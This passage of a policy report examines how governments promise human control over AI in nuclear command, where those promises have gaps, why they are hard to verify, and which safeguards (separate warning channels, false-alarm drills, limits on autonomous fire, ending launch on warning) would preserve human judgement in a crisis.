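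Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear-weapon states had done so among themselves. China's reasons for abstaining were similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS. Pakistan objected that the text ignored dangers outside nuclear command and overlooked differences in how states run their systems and how much they disclose. Pakistan's first objection is a good one, since AI used in conventional war could also lead to nuclear escalation.

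Mexico, which proposed the resolution, had softened it during the negotiations. Egypt regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland praised the changes for broadening support, but complained that the resolution did not address what human control of nuclear weapons requires. Switzerland also abstained on a paragraph about malfunctions, hacking and AI "hallucinations", which it thought confused ordinary computer faults with problems specific to AI. Mexico's concessions may have won over some undecided governments, but they won no votes from countries with nuclear weapons.

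The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for its 2026 session, which guarantees a place for discussion but not a new resolution. In a separate vote on the agenda item, 8 states opposed it and 44 abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

The United States had meanwhile turned against UN rules on military AI in general. It supported resolutions on military AI and on autonomous weapons in 2024, then voted against their successors in 2025. Klare reported that it said the 2025 resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. This suggests that the American vote on resolution 80/23 was at least partly about the UN and not only about nuclear command.

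Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference.

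### Trump, Xi and the Geneva talks

After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A month later, ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) still described the channel as a proposed alert system for AI problems that could threaten national security. Such a channel could help if one side's software did something its government had not intended, but it would not commit either side to human control.

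Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterward that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reported that none of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement. Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

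If Bessent's account is accurate, the agreement covers much more than the one Biden and Xi reached. It would include conventional weapons, and probably the choice of targets as well as the decision to fire. But requiring humans to be "involved" is weaker than requiring them to have control, since an operator who approves 80 targets an hour is involved in every decision but may have little control over the outcome. Taken literally, the agreement might also forbid a Patriot battery from firing in automatic mode, which neither government is likely to have intended. Without a text, officials in Washington and Beijing can each describe the terms in the way that suits them, whereas both can cite the same sentence from the narrower 2024 statement.

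The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have produced a great deal of text but little agreement. They are held under a 1981 treaty on conventional weapons and concern weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that support grew during 2025 for requiring "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states liked the phrase because it included both control and judgement. Austria and Pakistan thought that the laws of war already implied such a requirement, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance and not an existing legal duty.

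Negotiators also disagreed about which weapons to cover. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to include only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, partly to avoid restricting ordinary guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it. The narrower definition might leave out a drone that chose from a list of targets identified by a separate program, although the danger would be much the same.

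On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and others weakened the agreement and left open whether the rules would be legally binding, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding agreement. Rules on when a weapon may fire without approval could reduce the danger of a flash war. They would do less to reduce the danger of bad advice, because a program that recommends targets to an officer is not a weapon under the definition.

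### What the promises leave out

The table compares the promises by the parts of a decision they cover. The last row rests on Bessent's spoken account.

| Promise | Launch decision | Warning and advice | Conventional forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Yes, if the president decides | Only "critical" actions | No |
| United Kingdom, 2022 | Yes, at all times | Not mentioned | No |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Only "critical" actions | No |
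| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Yes, in carrying out the president's order | Checking of commanders' messages only | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Does not settle who decides on nuclear use | No | Weapons, but not advice |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Yes | Yes, within nuclear command | No |
| Trump and Xi, 2026 | Probably | Probably | Probably |

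Nearly all government promises about human control cover the launch decision, the step leaders are least likely to hand to a machine anyway. Coverage is weakest for early warning, intelligence analysis and conventional war, where armed forces already use AI or plan to.

Remarks by American commanders show how much the gap could matter. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse and interpret vast amounts of data. Kimball quotes this in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech to a gathering of Nobel laureates. In October 2024, a few weeks before Biden met Xi, the previous commander spoke of the potential to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively.

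Both remarks are consistent with the American promise. An analyst may check everything the software produces, or officials may have decided that this kind of analysis is not critical to informing a president. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the United States has not published a list of critical actions. The promise requires human control over interpreting data only if that step counts as critical, in which case someone should be able to explain who exercises that control and how. Otherwise, the promise would allow the scenario described earlier, in which a president who has received a week of misleading assessments keeps full authority to refuse a launch.

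None of the written promises about human control of nuclear weapons covers conventional forces. A government could keep its promise and still let software plan conventional strikes on command posts that an enemy uses for both nuclear and conventional war. Directive 3000.09 would apply to the weapons used in those strikes, but not to the software that suggested the targets.

Governments have not explained these gaps, but they probably expect AI to improve their warnings and do not want agreements with potential enemies to limit how they fight a conventional war. A broad promise could also be harmful. If a government agreed that a person must confirm every sensor reading, its officers might take longer to discover that an alarm was false.

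### Could anyone check?

Missiles are large and take a long time to build, so inspectors can count them, but software is much harder to inspect. A government could show inspectors one program and install another after they left. It would also have good reasons to refuse an inspection, since an adversary that learned how a warning system produces its assessments could deceive it more easily. RSIS notes that states design nuclear command systems to be isolated and opaque.

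Even complete access to the code would not be enough to verify human control, which also depends on people. An inspector might see an officer at a console with a "reject" button but could not tell from this whether the officer has time to use it or faces punishment for hesitating. When a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado in 2003, the crew had approved the shot, as the rules required, so a check of who had approved it would have found nothing wrong.

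Robin Geiss, head of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, told reporters in October 2026 that AI is entering so many areas, including early warning and reconnaissance, that "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control", ABC News reported. Inspectors need a clear threshold to judge whether a state has broken its promise. Gradual loss of control provides no such threshold, and the promises do not define one.

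Outsiders get some evidence from published government doctrines and budgets, officials' speeches, and procurement records that journalists find, such as those Danwatch found for the Russian command bunker. These sources can show that a government is buying AI for its warning centres. But they rarely show what an officer must do before a warning reaches the president, so a breach of a commitment to human control could remain hidden until a crisis.

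### Do promises help if nobody can check them?

One reason to doubt a government's promise to keep humans in control is that it would probably go on repeating the promise after breaking it. Suppose a state thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has automated its launch decisions. Suppose also that the rival would make the promise 90 per cent of the time if it kept humans in control, and 80 per cent of the time if it had automated. By Bayes' rule, hearing the promise lowers the state's estimate only from 10 to 9 per cent. The promise would be stronger evidence if a government that had automated were less willing to lie. If it would make the false promise only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent.

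That willingness depends on why a state would automate. A leader who wanted to frighten an enemy with an automatic launch system, like the fictional Putin in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, would have to announce it and so could not also promise human control. A leader who only wanted to ensure retaliation could make that promise and still automate, because a system like Perimeter can restrain its owner even if it is kept secret. A promise of human control is therefore better evidence that a state is not using automation as a threat than that it has no secret system.

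Governments have both kept and broken arms control promises that were not subject to inspection. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly built an enormous germ-weapons programme. But in 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, also without inspections. Both countries largely did so, although American officials later accused Russia of not finishing. By then these weapons were a burden to guard and had little military use, which probably explains much of the difference.

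An unverifiable promise can also influence the government that makes it, even if rivals don't believe it. An officer who thinks a new system leaves too little time for human review can cite the promise, and a legislator can ask how the Pentagon is keeping it. This effect is probably strongest in the United States, where Congress has put part of the promise into law, and weakest where officers and legislators cannot safely object. Shared wording also gives diplomats something to discuss. All five nuclear-weapon states have helped to fund the UN institute's new centre on AI and security, according to ABC News, although four of them voted against resolution 80/23 and China abstained.

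A promise of human control can do harm if people think it covers more than it does. For example, a parliament told that "humans will always decide" may stop asking about warning software. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) describes resolution 80/23 as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. National promises seem to be similarly cautious and limited.

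The comparison with 1991 suggests that governments will mostly keep the promise to let a person make the launch decision, because leaders want that power anyway. They would find it much harder to keep a promise to limit AI in warning, intelligence or conventional targeting, because AI is useful there and a rival could gain from cheating.

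## Which measures would keep human judgement effective in a crisis?

Most nuclear-armed governments have promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but not that this person will be able to judge well. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. A state could adopt many of these safeguards alone and in secret, but others would need a rival's cooperation.

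### What control requires

"Meaningful human control" is control by a person who has the time, information, understanding and authority to make a real choice. The British non-profit Article 36 coined the phrase for debates on autonomous weapons. Its *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the example of someone who is in the loop but has no real control, because they press a fire button whenever a light comes on and know nothing else.

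Article 36 (2016) listed four elements of human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and understandable, and its users need accurate information about their aim, the machine and the surroundings. Users must also be able to judge and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result. The group did not say how much of each is enough.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them. An image program that learned to tell wolves from huskies fails this test because it was really detecting the snow behind most of the wolves. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can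 do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for it.

Human control of the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 seems to have failed in two ways. The crew wanted to stop a missile, but the software's criteria also fitted a descending jet. The engineers could have known how broad those criteria were, while the crew had to answer for the shot, and apparently nobody was in both positions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that programmers may know a machine's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine.

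These writers disagree about how close a person must be to the act. Article 36 calls for a human legal judgement for each attack. Under the tracking and tracing conditions, a commander could in principle remain in control of a machine that chose its own targets. A Soviet leader who switched on Perimeter might have understood it fully and accepted the blame, which would satisfy the tracing condition. But Perimeter would have failed the tracking condition, because it could not have held back if the explosions had come from a single missile launched by mistake.

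A leader who deliberately starts a war can satisfy both conditions, so measures based on them can reduce uncontrolled escalation but not deliberate escalation.

### A warning channel without AI

A state could send one sensor's data to its officers without passing it through any AI software. For example, officers might see the radar's count of incoming objects, produced by simple fixed rules, on a separate screen beside the merged picture. This would guard against the fault in shared software described earlier, which can make two sensors show the same false alarm. NORAD's separately fed screens provided a similar check in June 1980.

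SIPRI's advice to cross-check several sources and systems is similar to this proposal. The main objection is that analysts may struggle to keep up with the data in a crisis, as Agahi notes. A simple channel would also miss faint signals that a learned program could detect. But the channel is meant only to check the main system, and it can do that even if it is less sensitive.

The state would have to pay for a second set of equipment and staff and keep it separate from the first. If the two programs shared training data, or one maintenance team updated both, both channels could again have the same fault. Officials would also need to decide in advance what happens when the channels disagree. If a warning were cancelled whenever the second channel was silent, an enemy could hide an attack by disabling that channel. Under a more sensible rule, disagreement would rule out "high confidence", and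 officers would have to tell the president why.

A separate channel would not have helped much in 1995, when the radar correctly detected a real Norwegian rocket. It also cannot make radar data arrive sooner.

### Showing doubt and contrary evidence

Software designers can make a display show the limits of a program's evidence. It could list the sensors that detected nothing, give other possible causes, and mark which readings led to the classification. This addresses both uncritical approval and biased advice, because officers can question a conclusion more easily when they see what supports it.

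The wolf-and-husky program came from an experiment on this point. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained the bad classifier and showed its results to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten of them trusted it, but only three did after seeing which parts of each picture it had used. In 2021, however, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's answer whether or not it was right. The results may differ because snow is an obviously bad reason, while wrong answers often come with plausible reasons.

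A confidence score of 95 per cent is trustworthy only if warnings with that score are correct about 95 times in 100, and nobody can check this for nuclear attacks. Engineers can use test launches to check scores for the narrower claim that an object is a missile. The display should therefore give a score for that claim and leave people to judge how likely an attack is.

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends both research to make such tools more reliable and purchasing standards that require them to be easy to monitor. When the advice comes from a language model, the display could also show the results of the country-swapping check described earlier.

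All this takes time to read. A president with seven minutes might have time for only one line of contrary evidence, and someone has to choose it. If the program chooses, it may leave out the same things it missed in its main assessment. An officer whose only job is to argue against the warning would be a better choice, provided they work from the raw data.

### Practising on false alarms

Armed forces could include false alarms in their drills without telling crews which alarms are false. The Patriot crews' training had neglected the machine's mistakes. Rehearsing such mistakes would expose operators to them more often and give them practice in looking for other evidence. Airport security agencies similarly insert fictional images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert.

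In a 2008 experiment, Elin Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some complacency remained. This was a small laboratory study, but it tested the training itself, whereas most evidence on automation bias only shows that the problem exists.

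IAPS wants training for commanders and technical staff as well as operators. That seems right, since the people who approve a response need to know how the software fails. Drills that always ended in a false alarm would teach crews to dismiss a real attack, so the proportion of false-alarm drills matters. Commanders who fear missing an attack will probably prefer too few of these drills to too many. Drills also need separate equipment, so that simulated attacks do not enter the live system as they did at NORAD. Even then, they cover only the faults that somebody has foreseen.

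### No automatic path from warning to retaliation

A state can build its command system so that no sensor reading can release a weapon unless a person acts. The safest way to do this is to physically separate the warning computers from the launch system, with no data link between them. A false warning could then cause a launch only if a person believed it.

In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre listed an agreement on strict human control of nuclear launches among possible confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to reduce the danger of misunderstanding. They offered the list for discussion and did not endorse every item. While running the Pentagon's AI centre, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan had already rejected an American "dead hand", an automated system for nuclear retaliation, calling nuclear launch "the ultimate human decision".

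Their paper also acknowledges the main argument for a dead hand, that leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning. A country that wanted one for this reason, or to make the kind of threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested, could refuse to sign an agreement, or sign it and cheat. CNAS thinks cheating would do the other signatories fairly little harm, because most states would sign only if they already meant to keep people in control, but this also means that the agreement would change little.

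A narrower ban, covering systems that fire on a warning but not those that wait for nuclear explosions, might achieve more. Russia could accept it and still keep Perimeter, if the system works as participants have described, and the ban would still rule out the systems most exposed to false alarms. But it would look like approval of systems that a single stray warhead could trigger.

The same paper suggests banning nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and aircraft that are designed to return to base. If one lost contact with its base, nobody could recall the nuclear weapon it carried. The paper's authors knew of no state that had deployed such a vehicle. Russia's Poseidon would fall outside the ban because it is a one-way weapon.

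### Limits on autonomous fire

Commanders can limit where a weapon operates by itself, for how long, and how often it may fire. Article 36 points out that they already do this with sensor-fused weapons, which search a small area after launch and attack the first object that matches a set pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. A school bus could also match the pattern, so the commander controls the weapon mainly by choosing an area with no buses and keeping the time short enough that none enter it.

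The longer a drone can fly, the larger the area it can reach. At 100 kilometres an hour, it can reach any point within 10 kilometres in six minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. In an hour it can reach an area a hundred times as large. A commander who knew what was in the smaller area could not know nearly as much about the larger one.

For a clash between two automated forces, a delay is the most useful limit. In the earlier example, the two sides exchanged thirty rounds of fire in a minute. If one side's software had to wait 60 seconds for a person before each shot at an enemy ship or launcher, they would exchange about one round in that minute. The delay slows the exchange even if only one side adopts it, since each round needs a move from both. It works much like the five-second trading pause, except that the other side can keep shooting.

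The main drawback of delaying fire for human approval is that a ship may sink while it waits, and a mass of incoming missiles leaves no time for approval. Commanders could reduce this risk by delaying only fire at the attacker and letting defences shoot at incoming weapons at once. Competition between rivals could still erode such limits, as Robert Work suggested. Article 36 feared that claims of better software would gradually be used to justify letting weapons operate over wider areas and for longer periods.

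Drones need a set limit on how long they can keep attacking after they lose radio contact with their operators, because they could otherwise fight on after a ceasefire. In January 1815, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived. A drone's software could enforce the time limit, although an enemy would then have a good reason to jam the signal.

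### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct nuclear fail-safe reviews that cover AI. It defines these as comprehensive, independent and periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

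In a good review, reviewers would trace a warning from the sensor to the president and look for what could go wrong at each step. In the 1970s, they might have noticed that NORAD was testing software on its live computer, or that the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. This measure doesn't require a treaty or trust between states, because each state can act on the findings in private.

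The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that two assumptions behind earlier reviews may not hold for AI: that systems behave largely as designed, and that engineers can test them adequately. It adds that the people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review team would need both kinds of expertise, but few people have the clearances and skills to join one.

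Software also changes quickly. If engineers updated a program monthly and reviewers came every five years, about sixty versions would enter service between visits. Reviews should therefore take place after major updates as well as at fixed intervals. An outside team is less likely than the military to blame a cheap part or a careless individual, a habit Sagan criticised. But no team can foresee every combination of faults, and the military can still ignore an outside team's advice.

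### Safeguards borrowed from nuclear weapons

An army that replaces people with machines also loses people who could refuse an order. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that no single hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe today, because officers and soldiers can question, delay or refuse it. If one commander could direct thousands of drones through software, a corrupted order would spread without resistance. Torges proposes adapting three kinds of protection from nuclear command.

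Authentication makes sure that forces act only on genuine orders. American nuclear weapons use coded locks for a similar reason. Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or program can reach. If ten separate programs each controlled a tenth of the drones, a fault in one would affect only that tenth, but if all ten ran the same AI model, the fault could affect every drone. The remaining protection is to have someone check the order itself, either by requiring a second person to approve it or by letting subordinates refuse it on narrow grounds, such as that it is illegal.

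Commanders have good reason to want authentication and containment, because both protect their control. They are more likely to resist a check on their own orders. In the United States, for example, two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile from a silo, but the president can order the launch without anyone's agreement.

Requiring two people to approve an order gives much less protection if both rely on the same source. Suppose each of two officials would approve one mistaken order in ten. If they judge independently, both will approve one in a hundred, but if both read the same AI summary, the figure could stay close to one in ten. Requiring a second approval could also let an enemy block an order by killing or cutting off either official. It therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as starting a large drone offensive, better than the defence of a ship under fire.

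None of this prevents a false alarm. A president who believed one would give an authentic order, and the system would carry it out.

### Ending launch on warning

The most direct way to give a president more time is to stop planning to launch missiles before an attack lands. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* contrasts launch on warning, which can leave leaders only minutes, with situations in which they may have days or weeks. Without launch on warning, a false alarm would usually become clear when no warheads arrived, as it did in Petrov's case.

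Politicians from both American parties have supported this idea. George W. Bush called for taking as many weapons as possible off high alert when he ran for president in 2000. In 2007 two former Republican secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, joined two Democrats, former defence secretary William Perry and former senator Sam Nunn, in calling for changes that would increase warning time. In 2013 Barack Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack, but kept the ability to do it.

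The usual objection to waiting is that a country could lose its missiles in silos. How much this matters depends on how much of its force is elsewhere. American silos have held about 400 warheads in recent years, or roughly 30 per cent of those on long-range missiles, and submarines carry the rest. Under the earlier rule, in which a mistaken launch is five times as bad as losing the whole force, a leader who stood to lose 30 per cent by waiting would launch only if more than 94 per cent sure of an attack. For a leader who stood to lose 70 per cent, the threshold would be 88 per cent. The crisis alarm in the earlier example, which had a 91 per cent chance of being real, would therefore lead the second leader to launch but not the first.

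The United States could end launch on warning much more easily than Russia could, since Russia keeps more of its force on land. Perry later went further and proposed retiring the American silo missiles altogether. Defenders of the silos reply that an attacker would have to use hundreds of warheads against them, and might be more willing to attack if it were sure the missiles would still be in their silos when those warheads arrived. But the attacker would still face retaliation from submarines. The stronger worry is that nobody would survive to order that retaliation, so ending launch on warning requires a command system that can survive an attack. Such a system would be expensive, but worth having in any case.

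A government could end launch on warning by changing its plans or its hardware. Plans are easy to change, but a rival can't verify the change and a frightened president could ignore it. Removing warheads or blocking silo doors would be visible and hard to reverse quickly. In a crisis, however, both sides might race to restore their missiles. The Obama administration's 2010 nuclear review warned that an enemy might attack before the other side had finished, and fear of such an attack could lead either side to strike first, as in Schelling's example of the burglar and the householder.

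An American decision would also do nothing about Russian false alarms. To give Moscow more time, the United States would have to keep its submarines further from Russian territory, a measure supported by the results of Barrett and colleagues' model. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards launch on warning, so a policy change by Washington alone might address a shrinking share of the danger. It would still remove the seven-minute deadline for one of the two largest arsenals, even if rivals cheated.

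### Rules for encounters between machines

Agreements with rivals have become harder to reach. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It still describes AI as one of the more promising subjects for cooperation. It argues that an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, although critics often say that AI changes too quickly for agreements to keep up.

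Horowitz and Scharre's main proposal for CNAS was an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by their ships. They also drew on maritime prize law, which for centuries governed what warships and privateers could do when they were months away from any superior and, much like a drone out of contact, could not ask for orders.

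Such rules would be easier to check than a promise about software because they would govern behaviour. An American officer can see whether a Chinese drone keeps its distance, but cannot inspect its code. Lawfare adds that clear rules give governments terms for accusing one another of violations, which is useful when the technology reveals little about intentions.

One possible rule is that an autonomous system may shoot only after someone has shot at it. If every state followed this rule, a machine could start a fight only by mistake, but one false detection would be enough. A drone that wrongly registered an attack would fire, and the rule would then allow its opponent to fire back. The rule would be safer if it allowed machines to shoot only at the incoming weapon and required a person to decide whether to attack its source.

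CNAS also discusses marking drones to show how autonomous they are, perhaps with lights or radio signals, and keeping them out of agreed areas. Markings help only if states have little reason to lie, and many systems switch between modes, which makes them harder to mark accurately. Agreed exclusion areas would be most useful in disputed territory, but neither country claiming it wants to acknowledge limits on what it may do there.

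The record of similar agreements is mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly clash in the Himalayas in 2020, but they mostly avoided firearms, as earlier agreements required. According to the CNAS paper, this probably saved lives. The clearest failure was over submarines in the First World War. Prize law required them to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed them to attack, so states abandoned the rules. States would face the same pressure to abandon an agreement on autonomous weapons if those weapons gained a great deal by shooting first.

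Both sides have shown interest. Zhou Bo, a Chinese senior colonel, suggested in 2020 that the two countries adopt confidence-building measures for military AI, citing the 1972 agreement. Horowitz returned to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which also suggests agreements on human involvement in early warning. Preparation has been modest. Founders Pledge gave CNAS only $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible.

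### Crisis communications

A leader who receives a warning might ask the other side what is happening. In October 1962 an important letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Washington, and the following June the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct line. Murphy (2026), in *Lost Signals*, asks whether leaders can still trust such hotlines as new technologies threaten them. An attacker might jam a line or use AI to imitate a leader's voice.

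CATALINK is a design for a sturdier crisis communication system. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) described it as a voluntary addition to existing hotlines, built from as few components as possible so that there is less to break or tamper with. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), a leader would type a text message on a simple device called the Puck. The Broker would then choose a route through a permanently active mesh network, whose many relays would keep messages moving if one link broke. Open-source technology would let each government examine the design. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports on a workshop that considered adding satellite links.

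The European Leadership Network considers CATALINK ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, and says they could do so without changing their policies or arsenals. Its cost and political risk therefore look low. Speed is more of a problem, because the Puck would send messages "in minutes". If a message took two minutes each way, a question and an answer would use up four of a president's seven minutes, not counting the time needed to translate and think about them. In a 26-second drone clash, the message would arrive after the shooting had ended.

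The answer might not help much either, because a government that had just launched a surprise attack would deny it. Suppose an innocent leader would deny the attack 99 per cent of the time and a guilty one 90 per cent. A denial would lower the estimated probability of an attack only from 91 per cent to about 90. A confession would be far more informative. If a leader admitted that one missile had been launched by accident and gave its target, this would explain what the sensors showed and give the other side a reason to wait.

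Crisis lines are more useful before and after the dangerous minutes of a crisis than during them. Governments can use them to warn of a missile test, explain an exercise or keep the response to a drone clash from growing. They work only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy therefore argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking as well as the AI incident line that American officials have planned. Messages must also reach the people watching the warning screens. In 1995 Norway notified Russia of a rocket launch, but the notice did not reach the radar operators.

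### Measures and failures compared

The table rates each measure against four failures. "Yes" means the measure acts directly on the failure, and "partly" means it helps in some cases. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested most of the measures in a crisis. No measure has a "yes" against biased advice, because a leader with time, reliable sensors and full authority can still choose from a misleading set of options.

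| Measure | False warning | Runaway interaction | Uncritical approval | Biased advice | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning channel without AI | Yes | No | Partly | No | Real launches that officers misread; radar data that arrive late |
| Showing doubt and contrary evidence | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Evidence nobody collected; leaders with no time to read it |
| Drills with false alarms | Partly | No | Yes | No | Faults nobody thought to rehearse |
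| No automatic retaliation | Partly | Partly | No | No | A person who orders a launch by mistake |
| Limits on autonomous fire | No | Yes | No | No | Slower escalation that people approve |
| Fail-safe reviews | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Changes made after the review; faults nobody can foresee |
| Authentication, containment and second approval | No | Partly | Partly | No | Genuine orders based on false information |
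| Ending launch on warning | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | False alarms in other countries; conventional escalation |
| Rules for autonomous encounters | No | Partly | No | No | States that gain by cheating; cyber operations |
| Crisis communications | Partly | No | No | Partly | Clashes that last seconds; false denials; unanswered calls |
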